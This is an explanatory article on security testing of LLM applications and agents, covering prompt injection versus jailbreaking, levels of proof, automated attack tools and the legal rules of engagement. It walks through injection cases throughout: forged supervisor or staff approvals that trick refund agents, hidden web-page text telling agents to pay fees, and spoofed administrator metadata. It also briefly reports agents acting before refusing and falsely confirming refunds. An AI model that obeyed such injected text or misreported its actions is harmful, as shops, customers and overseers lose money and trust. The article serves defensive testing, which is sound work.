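# Automated exploitation of LLM applications in security testing: benefits, limits and rules of engagement

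## What it means to exploit an LLM application

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next. An LLM application is software that handles requests using an LLM and other parts, such as databases, documents, tools and user accounts. Engineers call the application an agent when it chooses actions itself and carries them out through tools, often over many steps. Companies now use agents to answer customers, update records and move money.

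Security testers look for ways an attacker could misuse an LLM application. Some testers stop once they have found and reported a weakness. Others go on to exploit it, which means using it to cause an effect the owner did not permit, such as a payment to the wrong person. They often use an attacking tool, a program that generates and tries attacks automatically and may itself contain a language model. An exploit gives the owner better evidence than a warning, but the tester has to deliberately cause the kind of event the owner wants to prevent. It therefore matters exactly where identifying a weakness becomes exploiting it.

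### The parts of the application

Take an invented example, a customer-support assistant for an online shop. The shop's ticket system passes each incoming email to the assistant with the request to deal with it. The assistant looks up the order, writes a reply and sometimes issues a refund. It has these parts:

- The model writes the replies and chooses which tool to use.
- The system prompt is a standing text from the shop's developers, which the software places ahead of everything else the model reads. It describes the assistant's job and the refund policy: the shop refunds an order only once the goods have come back.
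- Retrieved documents are texts that the software fetches for the request at hand, here the email, the earlier messages in its thread and the shop's help pages.
- Tools are functions that the model calls by writing out a name and some values. The assistant has one to search customer records, one to send email and one to issue refunds. The refund tool's own code rejects any amount above $100, and larger refunds go to a member of staff.
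- Permissions settle what each tool may read or change, and on whose behalf.
- The database holds the customer records, the orders and the ledger of refunds.

The shop's $100 refund limit is written in code, while its refund rule about returned goods is only a sentence in the system prompt.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which these parts typically work. The agent receives its prompts, may fetch documents or reason about a plan, and writes a tool call. The surrounding software executes the call, the result goes into the agent's memory, and the loop starts again. To handle one email about a faulty kettle, the refund assistant can go through the loop three times, to search the records, issue the money and reply, and each round adds to the text that the model reads next.

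Permissions deserve more attention than they usually get. *Confused Deputies in Slack* (Beede), a poster at the 2026 DEF CON hacking conference, reports on a month of attacks against two agents in daily use at a company. The agents acted with the rights of over-privileged service accounts, regardless of the rights of the person asking. If the refund assistant works that way, its search tool can open every customer's file no matter who wrote the email. Real systems can also have many more parts than the refund assistant. *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) explains such attacks using a fictional travel agent with a main agent, two subordinate agents, separate servers for flights, payments and email, and a database behind them all. Amit counts the whole connected system as open to attack, of which the chat box is only the visible part.

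### One stream of text

Before the model runs, the software joins the system prompt, the request and the tool results into a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), so the shop's refund policy and a stranger's email become parts of the same text. Special markers show where each part begins and who supposedly wrote it. Only these markers separate the parts, since nothing in the model's architecture does (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*).

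In SQL injection, a similar problem in older software, an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the field's contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never get an equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token and does not distinguish data from instructions. He prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can manipulate into using its privileges on their behalf. An owner should therefore judge the worst case as if the attacker had direct access to the model's tools.

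The markers have some effect, but its size has to be measured. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activations, which role the model assigns to a piece of text. The training passages were identical except for the markers around them, so the classifiers could learn only the markers' effect on the activations. The researchers then marked text that sounds like a user's request as tool output. If the markers determined the role, the classifiers should have labelled this text "tool" nearly every time. For three of the models, they put "user" at 79 to 88 per cent and "tool" below 20 per cent. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the classifiers found the least role confusion to 70 per cent where they found the most.

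That second result is a correlation, but a further experiment supports a causal reading. When the researchers rephrased one family of attack texts to keep the argument but remove the telltale style, the success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent. In the same paper, plain injections succeeded only 0 to 2 per cent of the time on every model but one, so a model can resist crude attempts and still have no dependable boundary.

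### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type the text as the user (direct injection) or hide it in content that the model reads (indirect injection). Vissers and Van hamme (2026) give an example of indirect injection at a real bank in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*. They sent €0.02 to a customer's account, with instructions in the transfer's description field. When the customer made an ordinary request for recent transactions, the bank's assistant fetched that description and delivered a phishing message.

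An email to the refund assistant is also indirect injection, because the ticket system makes the request and the email arrives as material to process. This is debatable, since the sender is a customer and in a sense a user, but it makes little difference to the test because the sender has no authority over refunds either way.

Jailbreaking aims at something else, namely to get the model past its own safety training so that it produces content its maker prohibits. The programmer Simon Willison, who gave prompt injection its name, objected to the mixing of the terms in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (Willison (2024) wrote it after seeing people say one and mean the other). His criterion, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, is that prompt injection requires an application to join trusted text from its developer with untrusted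 text from outside. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* goes the other way and classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. (OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit foundation whose lists of common weaknesses many testers work from.)

A single conversation can contain both direct injection and jailbreaking. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* recounts how people got Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to drop its instruction to talk only about shopping and then list places to acquire dangerous chemicals. On Willison's definitions, overriding the shopping instruction is direct injection and obtaining the list is jailbreaking. The distinction matters when commissioning a test, because a shop that orders "prompt injection testing" in OWASP's broad sense could receive a report full of offensive model output without learning whether its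 refund process can be exploited.

### Four levels of proof

Testers' claims about an injection differ a great deal in what stands behind them. It helps to sort them into four levels:

1. A suspected weakness: the tester has a reason to think that an attack would work, and has not shown it.
2. Controlled output: the model writes what the tester wanted it to write.
3. An unauthorised action or disclosure: the application does or reveals something that the owner's rules forbid.
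4. A consequence: the owner or the users lose something by it, such as money, privacy or service.

Identification ends with controlled output. Exploitation begins with the unauthorised action or disclosure.

A tester can record a suspected weakness in the refund assistant without attacking it, by reading the design and noting that strangers can supply text to a model that has access to a refund tool.

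Next the tester sends an email about an $80 order, none of which has been returned to the shop. Further down, in text meant for the model, the email claims that a supervisor has already approved the refund. The assistant replies that $80 is on its way. The tester has now steered the output, but a reply is weak evidence of what the application did. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a task in which a support agent must confirm a goodwill credit although none of its tools can issue one, so any confirmation is false. A reply can also hide a successful attack. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) reports that agents on two common frameworks frequently carried out a harmful action first and refused it afterwards. A tester who read only the refusals would have recorded those attacks as failures.

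A screenshot of a reply proves even less than the reply itself. In spring 2026, screenshots circulated that appeared to show McDonald's support bot writing computer code. A source familiar with the matter told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit and that the images were probably fraudulent.

An exploit reaches the level of an unauthorised action when, for example, the tester finds an $80 refund in the ledger for an order with no return. Whether the refund is unauthorised depends on a rule stated beforehand. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for customer-service agents, a $75 store credit is legitimate when the account holds a matching pre-approved entry, and the attacker's task is to obtain the same kind of payout without one. The tool call can look identical in both cases, so a tester who does not know the shop's policy cannot tell an exploit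 from a legitimate payout.

Sometimes the output itself is the forbidden effect. In one run from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a refund agent planned to keep its internal notes from the customer, but then sent the customer a reply that mentioned concerns about past refund behaviour. The reply itself was the disclosure, so no tool had to malfunction. The phishing message in the bank's assistant is another example. The level depends on who receives the text and what it contains.

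Showing that an exploit had a consequence takes facts from outside the application. If the shop's accountants reverse the $80 the next morning, the shop has lost some staff time. If nobody notices, the attacker can repeat the trick, because the $100 limit applies to each refund and not to the total. Attackers seem to work within such limits. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes web pages with hidden text instructing visiting agents to pay a small fee. The security company Zscaler discovered the pages, and one of its researchers suspects that the attacker chose sums of $1 to $5 to stay within agents' spending limits. When Zscaler tested 26 models in an agent with payment tools, inside a sandbox (an isolated test environment), 4 paid. The attacker's real wallet had received some payments, but none for the sum the page asked for. These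 findings are good evidence that the page can cause an unauthorised action in a laboratory, but they are not evidence that it had a victim.

A better-known demonstration has the same gap. In *Pwn the Enterprise* (2025), a researcher at the security company Zenity described hijacking an email-reading customer-service agent, modelled on one that Microsoft had presented as McKinsey's, and extracting its entire customer database. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* reports that Zenity had built a replica and connected it to a sandbox. Microsoft paid a bounty for the flaw and fixed it, but McKinsey's customers were not affected.

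### Ways in around the model

An attacker can exploit software faults instead of, or as well as, misleading the model. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes the closest published parallel to the refund assistant. An email contained an invented earlier exchange, which the support console displayed as a genuine message from staff. The agent took it for an internal approval and refunded $4,200. The example uses a placeholder company, so it shows how the attack works but doesn't document a loss at a particular firm. The model accepted the message too readily, but the console had already attributed it to the wrong sender, which is an ordinary programming fault.

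Other cases in the same article depend even more on conventional errors. In one, the application checked the sender using one address in an email but looked up the account using another, so an outsider could pass the check and retrieve someone else's data. In another, the back end accepted an identifier from the customer without sanitizing it, so instead of the company's own record, the agent fetched a file the attacker had uploaded.

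OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends combining attacks on the model with conventional security testing, and sending crafted tool calls directly to the access controls, bypassing the model. This second test would quickly expose the flaw in the refund assistant. A call for $101 fails because the code enforces the limit, but a call for $80 on an order with no return succeeds because only the system prompt mentions returns. The refund tool should therefore itself check the database for a return. Amit gives the same advice for back-end tools in general. The model would be just as easy to confuse after this fix, but this email would no longer obtain a refund.

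### Where exploitation falls in a whole test

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (October 2026) divides the red teaming (testing by simulated attack) of a generative AI system into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. Before exploitation, the tester agrees the scope, gathers information about the target and maps the points where outsiders can reach it. A suspected weakness usually comes from this earlier work.

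The manual uses "exploitation" more broadly than the definition used for the four levels. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, the exploitation phase in the July draft covers prompt injection, jailbreaks, the poisoning of training data and knowledge bases, and the extraction of models. A tester could therefore complete that phase by achieving only controlled output. An owner who reads in a report that exploitation was completed should ask which effect the tester obtained.

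The draft covers consequences under impact assessment, which measures what data the attack exposed, how far the damage extends and how severe it is. Persistence comes between the two and concerns whether a compromise survives the session in which it began. For the refund assistant, the planted approval would stay in the email thread, and the model would read it again whenever a new message arrived. The attacker could then receive several $80 refunds instead of one without doing anything more.

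## Choosing how far the test should go

Before testing begins, the owner of an LLM application has to decide what the testers should do when they find a weakness. They can report it without exploiting it, prove it by causing a single unauthorised action or disclosure, or carry the exploit through to its consequence to learn how much the owner stands to lose. The right choice can differ between findings, because it depends on what people still doubt about each one.

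### What a working exploit adds

An AI agent runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It chats with customers, sets prices and orders stock. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) attacked the agent with GPT-Red, a language model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. They gave the model a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three goals: to make the agent cut an expensive item to the minimum price of $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red achieved all three. Its attack on the live agent used invented metadata to make the message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

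A reviewer could have predicted this from the design and reported that the agent might believe a false claim of authority. The operator could have replied that the model would probably recognize the claim as false, or that a later check would catch it. The exploit ruled out both replies. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), OpenAI reported the flaws, and new safeguards were in testing by mid-July.

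Exploitation also removes false alarms, such as when the model says it issued a refund but didn't. Hofer and colleagues ran their attacks in an environment that checks afterwards whether an email was sent or money moved. But automatic grading can go wrong. When Wallace and colleagues replayed old human-written attacks against a newer model, GPT-5.6, the grader recorded one success, which turned out on inspection to be a mistake.

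Small faults are hard to rate without an exploit, because they may combine. Suppose reviewers list three in the refund assistant: the ticket system displays a forged message as if staff had written it, the refund tool does not check that the item was returned, and the $100 limit applies to each refund separately. Someone who rates these one at a time may call each minor. An attacker would use them together, and whether that works depends on the other parts of the system the attack must pass through, such as a fraud filter that nobody mentioned. If testing the exploit shows that the filter stops it, the shop has good reason to keep the low rating.

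Testers and developers often disagree about severity because testers argue from the worst case and developers from the likely one. Without new evidence, these arguments can go on for weeks. A test that produces a refund in the ledger shows that the attack can work, but one success doesn't show how often it would.

### What it costs

GPT-Red's third goal was to cancel somebody else's order. That may be a nuisance in one office, but in the shop's live system a customer would never receive their parcel. An attack through the refund assistant's search tool could copy real customers' records into the tester's logs, so the test itself would cause a data breach. Contest organisers avoid this by excluding live systems. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan uses sandboxes, requires a person to drive each agent and bars anyone who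 ignores a misbehaving agent.

Proving that a weakness can be exploited also takes time, and the weakness stays open meanwhile. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) describes an automated agent from the security firm Dreadnode that ran 674 attacks on one of Meta's models in about three hours, but a comprehensive assessment takes closer to days. If a repair takes an afternoon, the shop should make it first and then use the attack to test it.

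Some exploits only prove what the application's owner already accepts. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated prompt injection, notes a growing view that developers can contain the problem but will probably never eliminate it. It cites earlier work on twelve defences, most of which had originally reported near-zero attack success. Once the attacker adapted, most of the twelve let through over 90 per cent of attacks. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a competition in which 464 people attacked agents built on 13 leading models and succeeded against all 13. An owner who accepts these findings learns little from seeing their own model fooled, and would learn more from testing the model's tools directly.

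However, an owner may agree that the risk exists and still give the repair low priority until they see money move. A single exploit can be justified in that situation, but its purpose is then to persuade the owner rather than to learn more about the risk.

### Three findings on the refund assistant

Suppose a tester reads the configuration and notices that the search tool uses an account with access to every customer's file. The developers agree that this is wrong and can restrict the account's access in a day. The tester should report the problem without trying to exploit it, because an exploit would mean opening a customer's file, and the repair is the same whether or not the model can be manipulated into doing that.

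The email with the false supervisor's approval calls for a proof because the assistant replied that $80 was on its way, but the developers suspect that it never issued the refund. The tester should place an order under a test account, obtain one unauthorised refund, confirm it in the ledger and stop, since a second refund would not make the proof more convincing. The model may refuse the same email several times before it complies, so the shop should also agree how many attempts it will allow.

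The finance department accepts that this trick works, but puts the loss at $80 and the priority at low. The testers think that an attacker could collect $80 again and again on the same order, because the planted approval stays in the email thread. Who is right depends on whether the payment provider rejects a second refund, which neither side can read from the shop's code. Here the testers should carry the exploit through, on a copy of the system connected to the provider's test service, and continue until something stops the refunds or they reach an agreed total. If eight refunds go through, the loss is $640 and still growing, and the shop has a reason to switch the refund tool off until the repair is ready. If the second one bounces, finance was right. (The test service has to apply the same check for duplicates as the live one, or the test answers nothing.)

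### Fixed libraries, adaptive tools and human testers

If the owner wants proof, someone has to find an attack that works. If they fail, the application may be safe or the search may have been poor, so the search method matters. A fixed attack library is a collection of prewritten texts that a program sends unchanged. An adaptive tool uses the target's responses to rewrite its attacks. Human testers can do the same by hand, and can also attack something that nobody listed.

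Attack libraries are cheap and repeatable, which makes them good for checking that an old fault has not returned, but they become outdated. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human-written attacks from the 2025 competition, yet some new attacks that GPT-Red wrote for the same scenarios succeeded, at a rate that Wallace and colleagues put below 4 per cent. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so an attacker it had not trained against might do better. Attacks may also fail to transfer between models. Hofer and colleagues found that attacks developed on small open models did not work on GPT-5, whereas an adaptive tool that could query GPT-5 succeeded about 5 per cent of the time.

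Jannawar (2026) makes a bolder claim for adaptation in a master's thesis, *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, which concludes that attacks that evolve over several rounds defeat targets that resist all 279 prompts in a library. The evidence is thin because the thesis tabulates only one evolutionary run for each of three targets, and the library had already succeeded against all three. The thesis's comparison with manual testing mostly describes what Jannawar expected to find.

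### The study of 214,271 attempts

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed far more data in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, covering 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a free practice site run by their employer, Dreadnode. Dreadnode also builds automated attack tools, so it has an interest in the result. The users worked on 30 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to extract a secret string, the flag, from an LLM application. In some challenges the flag is in the system prompt, and in at least one it is in a database that the model can query. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 47.6 per cent for manual ones.

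These percentages treat one user's whole effort at one challenge as a single unit, which counts as a success if the user ever solved the challenge. Only 1.97 per cent of individual attempts succeeded. Users tried 3.96 challenges each on average, or about 6,600 efforts in total, and only 347 of those involved automation. An effort counted as automated even if the user had also worked by hand, as happened in 187 of the 347. The mixed efforts succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time and the purely automated ones 76.9 per cent.

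The gap does not measure what a tester would gain by switching to automation, because the users in the study chose their own methods. Those who wrote attack programs probably knew more about security and were more determined, so they might have solved more challenges by hand as well. But Mulla and colleagues point out that people have little reason to automate a puzzle they can solve in five minutes, so automation tends to get the harder ones. That bias could make automation look worse than it is. Nobody can tell from these data which effect is larger.

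The labels are also a problem because the researchers had to infer from the records whether each session was automated or manual. They first labelled sessions with over 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used a trained classifier and language models for less obvious cases. A user who gave up after five tries would therefore normally count as a manual failure. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, so the comparison partly reflects how long users kept trying.

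The advantage of automation may be persistence, since a program can easily make hundreds of attempts. In one challenge, an automated session failed 613 times to extract the flag from a database. The next attempt succeeded, although the reply began with a refusal. In another challenge, a person needed only 12 attempts, succeeding by asking for a riddle about the secret.

### Comparisons from 2026

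A newer comparison fixes the task and target. Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe and had models replace the human-written attacks with new ones against the same target, GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without practising on the target. It did better with practice, and GPT-Red did best. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human testers.

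The human contestants had mixed experience, however, and their scenarios already specified where the attack text would go and what it should achieve. Wallace and colleagues deny that GPT-Red is better than people in general, who may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it did not consider. A shop cannot use GPT-Red because OpenAI keeps it for internal use, so the results for GPT-5.5 are probably a better guide to what a commissioned tool could do.

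Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) describes another contest in which skill made a large difference. The contest compared 958 human teams with 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human teams across all participants, but only 1.69 times as high among the top 5 per cent, and the best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team. The tasks covered security in general rather than LLM applications in particular, so the contest is only indirect evidence here.

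For the refund assistant, the shop can run a library first because doing so takes few resources, but it should not dismiss a finding just because the library failed. An adaptive tool suits the false approval, where the goal is definite and the ledger shows whether the attack worked. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise considers automation useful for clearly scoped exercises, and warns that deciding what counts as a failure is often subjective. Probably only a person would notice that the ticket system displays forged messages as genuine, because nobody would have thought to give the tool that goal. However, Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models, because agents have made the work more technical.

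### Which choice fits which finding

Several of these conditions can hold at once. If they point to different choices, the risk to real customers should decide.

| Condition | Report the weakness | Prove it once | Carry it through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone accepts the finding, and the repair is the same either way | Yes | Only to test the repair | No |
| The only evidence of an action is the model's own reply | Not enough | Yes | Not yet |
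| People agree that the attack works but not on what it could cost | Not enough | Not enough | Yes, on a copy |
| Several minor faults may combine | Not enough | Yes, if one action would show it | Yes, if the loss builds up over several steps |
| A fixed library failed, and nobody has tried anything else | Yes, as unproven | Yes, with an adaptive tool or a human tester | Not yet |
| Proof would put real customers' data or money at risk, and there is no copy to test on | Yes | No | No |

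## Getting permission and writing the rules of engagement

Once the shop has decided what the test should prove, it needs permission to run it. A criminal and a hired tester could send the same email to trick the refund assistant into paying out $80, and computer-misuse law distinguishes them largely by whether they had authorisation. The shop can authorise attacks on its own systems, but not on the other companies' systems that the assistant depends on.

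### Whose consent the test needs

Suppose the shop rents its ticket system. An attack email then passes through several companies on its way to a refund. An email provider delivers it and the ticket system displays it. The shop's code, running on a cloud host's machines, passes the text to a model on the model provider's servers. If the attack works, a payment provider moves the money. Everyone on this path has a different interest in the test:

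- The shop controls the assistant's code, system prompt, refund rules and customer database, and can authorise attacks on all of them. Whoever signs for the shop needs the authority to do so, which an enthusiastic developer may not have.
- The model provider sets terms on what its customers may send to the model, and these may prohibit the very inputs that a test requires.
- The cloud host serves other customers from the same data centre, so its terms may restrict heavy automated traffic.
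- The ticket, email and payment companies have agreed to let the shop use their services, which is different from letting a tester attack them.
- Customers and staff have agreed to nothing. The shop can hardly ask every customer, so the test should stay out of their records and inboxes altogether.

Breaking the model provider's terms could do more damage than the test itself. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) reports cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. If the shop tests through the account that serves its customers, a suspension would take customer support offline. The shop should ask the provider for written consent and run the test through a separate account. The attacking tool often uses a model too, possibly from a different provider, so the tester has to check that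 provider's terms as well.

When the shop permits a test, it gives up its own right to object, but it cannot give up the payment provider's. The code-hosting company GitHub tells people who test its products that it cannot bind a third party, which may take legal action or go to the police regardless of what GitHub has promised.

Whether a test needs an outside company's consent depends partly on whether it merely uses that company's system or tries to make it misbehave. The email provider carries the attack email like any other message, so its ordinary terms may already permit the test. The forged staff message, however, exploits a fault in how the ticket system displays messages. The shop may be able to try the forgery in its own rented workspace if the vendor's terms allow that, but a tester who probes the vendor's servers to find out why the forgery works needs the vendor's consent.

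Testing on a copy removes the need for permission from some of these parties. A local mail server can replace the email provider, and the payment provider's test service can replace its live one. The shop usually still needs the model provider's permission, because it cannot copy a model that it only rents. If a company refuses or never answers, the shop has to leave that company's system out of the test. The final report should mention the gap, because an attacker would not ask for permission before targeting that system.

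### What each kind of document permits

Four kinds of document deal with permission, and people easily confuse them.

A test contract binds only the parties who sign it. It names the tester, the systems, the dates and the effects the tester may cause. It can permit actions that hardly any public testing policy would, such as paying out a shop's money on a false claim.

In a bug bounty, an organization invites outsiders to look for flaws in the systems on a published list, called the scope, and pays them for valid reports. If the shop's bounty covers only its website, it doesn't permit anyone to attack the refund assistant, even if the results would be useful.

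A vulnerability disclosure policy explains how outsiders should report a flaw and how the organisation expects them to behave while looking for one. It usually doesn't offer payment. Some policies invite testing under stated rules, while others only provide a way to report flaws, so a tester has to read the policy before relying on it.

A safe harbor is an organisation's promise to treat good-faith research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. It does not add to the systems that people may test. HackerOne, which runs bounty and disclosure programmes for other organisations, tells its customers that adopting a safe harbor leaves the programme's scope unchanged.

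A commissioned tester should insist on the contract. The other documents are general invitations to strangers, and a tester who deliberately moves money should not have to argue afterwards that one of them covered it. People can disagree about permission even when a policy exists, as they did in the case of Lilli, McKinsey's in-house AI assistant.

### How safe harbors came to cover AI

Safe harbors began with conventional security research. Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven AI companies in March 2024 and found that some had safe harbors, but mainly for traditional problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. The same companies' usage policies prohibited jailbreaking and other attempts to make a model misbehave. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

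The researchers proposed that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue anyone who did good-faith research and followed its disclosure policy. Under a technical safe harbor, it would also make reasonable efforts not to penalise the researcher's account, offer a transparent appeal and reinstate accounts it had suspended by mistake. The second promise matters because a researcher who loses access cannot continue, even if nobody sues.

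Attackers could also claim to be researchers, but Longpre and colleagues argue that they would gain nothing by it, because the protection depends on conduct, which a court or reviewer can examine afterwards. This is convincing for lawsuits but less so for suspensions, since a provider has to decide about an account while suspicious requests are still arriving. Longpre and colleagues recognise this difficulty and suggest that universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers in advance.

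Their evidence that company policies discourage research comes from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues. They point out that this sample leaves out people the policies had already deterred. The discussions show that the problem existed, but not how common it was.

After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" before the paper appeared. Progress elsewhere was slow. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that any of its customers can adopt. It contains most of the legal promise from 2024 but little of the technical one.

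### HackerOne's text, clause by clause

"We" and "us" in HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* refer to the organisation that adopts it, so if the shop adopted it, the shop would be making the promises.

Good-faith AI research means accessing or using an AI system to test, evaluate, investigate or correct "a potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". Researchers must work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and use what they learn primarily to make the system or its users safer. The phrase "unintended outcome" makes this definition broader than HackerOne's older safe harbor for conventional software, which covers only a "security flaw or vulnerability". For example, the new definition would cover research into the refund assistant promising a refund that it never issues, even though nobody has broken into anything.

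The exclusions are examples of conduct that "may be inconsistent" with the definition. They include withholding findings until someone pays, causing unnecessary damage, exfiltrating (copying out) sensitive data, and duplicating the system to build a competing product. The word "may" leaves room for argument. Suppose a researcher makes the assistant reveal one real customer's address to prove the search tool has too much access. The researcher could say the proof required a real record, and the shop could answer that a planted one would have worked. The statement asks researchers to make contact before doing anything borderline, which would have avoided this dispute.

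The exemption from terms of service lifts, "on a limited basis", any restriction in the adopter's terms or acceptable use policy that would interfere with the research. Without it, the shop could promise not to sue while its own terms still banned the test. The exemption does not cover the model provider's terms. It also includes no explicit promise to keep the researcher's account open or restore it, a protection Longpre and colleagues wanted from a technical safe harbor.

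The adopter also promises not to sue researchers or report them, even if they bypass technical protections. If someone else takes legal action, the adopter will make it known that the research was in good faith, provided the researcher asks and the adopter has the information. This could help in court, but the adopter does not offer to pay for a lawyer.

Under the third-party limit, all of this applies only to AI systems that the adopter owns or controls. The shop controls the refund assistant but not the model inside it. If a tester finds a jailbreak that works wherever that model is used, the shop's protection covers trying it on the assistant but not on the model provider's own chat service.

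The protection also applies only to research reported while the programme is active. It is less clear whether the protection extends to a system that the adopter owns but has not listed in the programme's scope. The promise covers systems "owned or controlled by us", but the clause about bypassing protections refers to "the AI system in scope". A researcher should ask before assuming that unlisted systems are covered.

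HackerOne also advises customers not to decide alone whether research was in good faith, and not to withdraw protection retroactively. This advice appears in its guidance but not in the statement itself, so an organisation that agrees with it should write it into its own policy.

### How IBM's and GitHub's terms compare

IBM and GitHub wrote their terms for security research in general. IBM (2025) limits exploitation more tightly than HackerOne's text does, while GitHub keeps more control over how it interprets its promise.

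| Question | HackerOne's AI text | IBM | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| What research does it cover? | Flaws, vulnerabilities and unintended outcomes in AI systems | Security flaws and vulnerabilities | Security research under its bug bounty |
| How far may an exploit go? | No fixed point, but without harm or unnecessary damage | Only far enough to confirm the weakness | As far as the bounty's rules allow |
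| What about sensitive data? | Exfiltration may end the protection | Stop at once, notify IBM and tell nobody else | No compromise of data beyond what the bounty permits |
| Who judges good faith? | Both sides together, according to HackerOne's guidance | The policy names nobody | GitHub alone |
| What if a third party sues? | The adopter confirms the good faith, if asked | IBM makes its authorisation known | GitHub makes the researcher's compliance known |

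Under terms like IBM's, a researcher could probably obtain one $80 refund from the assistant to confirm the weakness, but a second would go beyond confirmation. IBM also bars using an exploit to reach other systems and social engineering, such as phishing. An email that deceives only a model probably doesn't count as social engineering, but if the ticket system passes it to an employee, the researcher has tried to deceive a person. Terms like these suit a single proof, so a shop that wants to know how much it could lose in total needs a contract that permits more.

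GitHub reserves the "sole right" to judge whether a researcher acted in good faith, which is the kind of clause that Longpre and colleagues most wanted companies to drop. A researcher can reduce the risk by asking first, which GitHub treats as a significant factor in its decision. GitHub offers more protection when a report affects another company. It passes on non-identifying details only after it has told the researcher and that company has committed in writing not to take legal action. The shop could borrow this clause, since a report on the forged staff message would affect the ticket vendor.

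IBM also declares that good-faith research "shall not be considered a data breach". IBM can commit itself to that view, but a privacy regulator applies the law's definition. HackerOne claims only that clear authorisation may help distinguish research from a reportable breach under some privacy laws. Either way, the shop would still have to check its legal duties if a tester saw a real customer's file.

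### The law behind the promises

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) criminalizes several kinds of computer access "without authorization" and some access that exceeds the person's permission. It also allows civil lawsuits. *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a chapter of the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, contains a May 2022 charging policy under which prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant carried out, and intended, good-faith security research.

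The policy also rules out charges based only on breaking a public website's terms of service. For a charge of exceeding authorised access, code or configuration must divide the computer into separate areas, such as files or user accounts. A typical case would be a web service user who is allowed to open only their own account but opens someone else's. Reading another customer's file through the refund assistant's search tool looks similar. The $80 refund is harder to classify, because only a sentence in the system prompt forbids it. Prosecutors might regard that sentence as configuration or merely as company policy, and they could also consider other offences, such as fraud.

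This policy is guidance for prosecutors. It gives researchers no rights they can enforce in court, and it does not stop a company from suing. When the Department of Justice announced the policy, it warned that claiming to do research is "not a free pass" for people who act in bad faith, such as those who find flaws to extort the owner. Prosecutors also treat access as unauthorised once a person receives and understands a clear written withdrawal of permission. If the shop orders a test to stop, continuing could therefore be a crime as well as a breach of contract.

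CyberScoop describes HackerOne's text as an attempt to get companies to offer AI researchers similar protection. Longpre and colleagues caution that a company's safe harbor protects against civil claims but not criminal prosecution. Still, clear authorisation from a system's owner should make it hard to argue that access to that system was unauthorised.

Copyright law raises a separate problem. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption to study biased, sexually explicit or infringing output from generative AI, and the Librarian refused (Federal Register, 2024). The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, agreed that the research was important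 but found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

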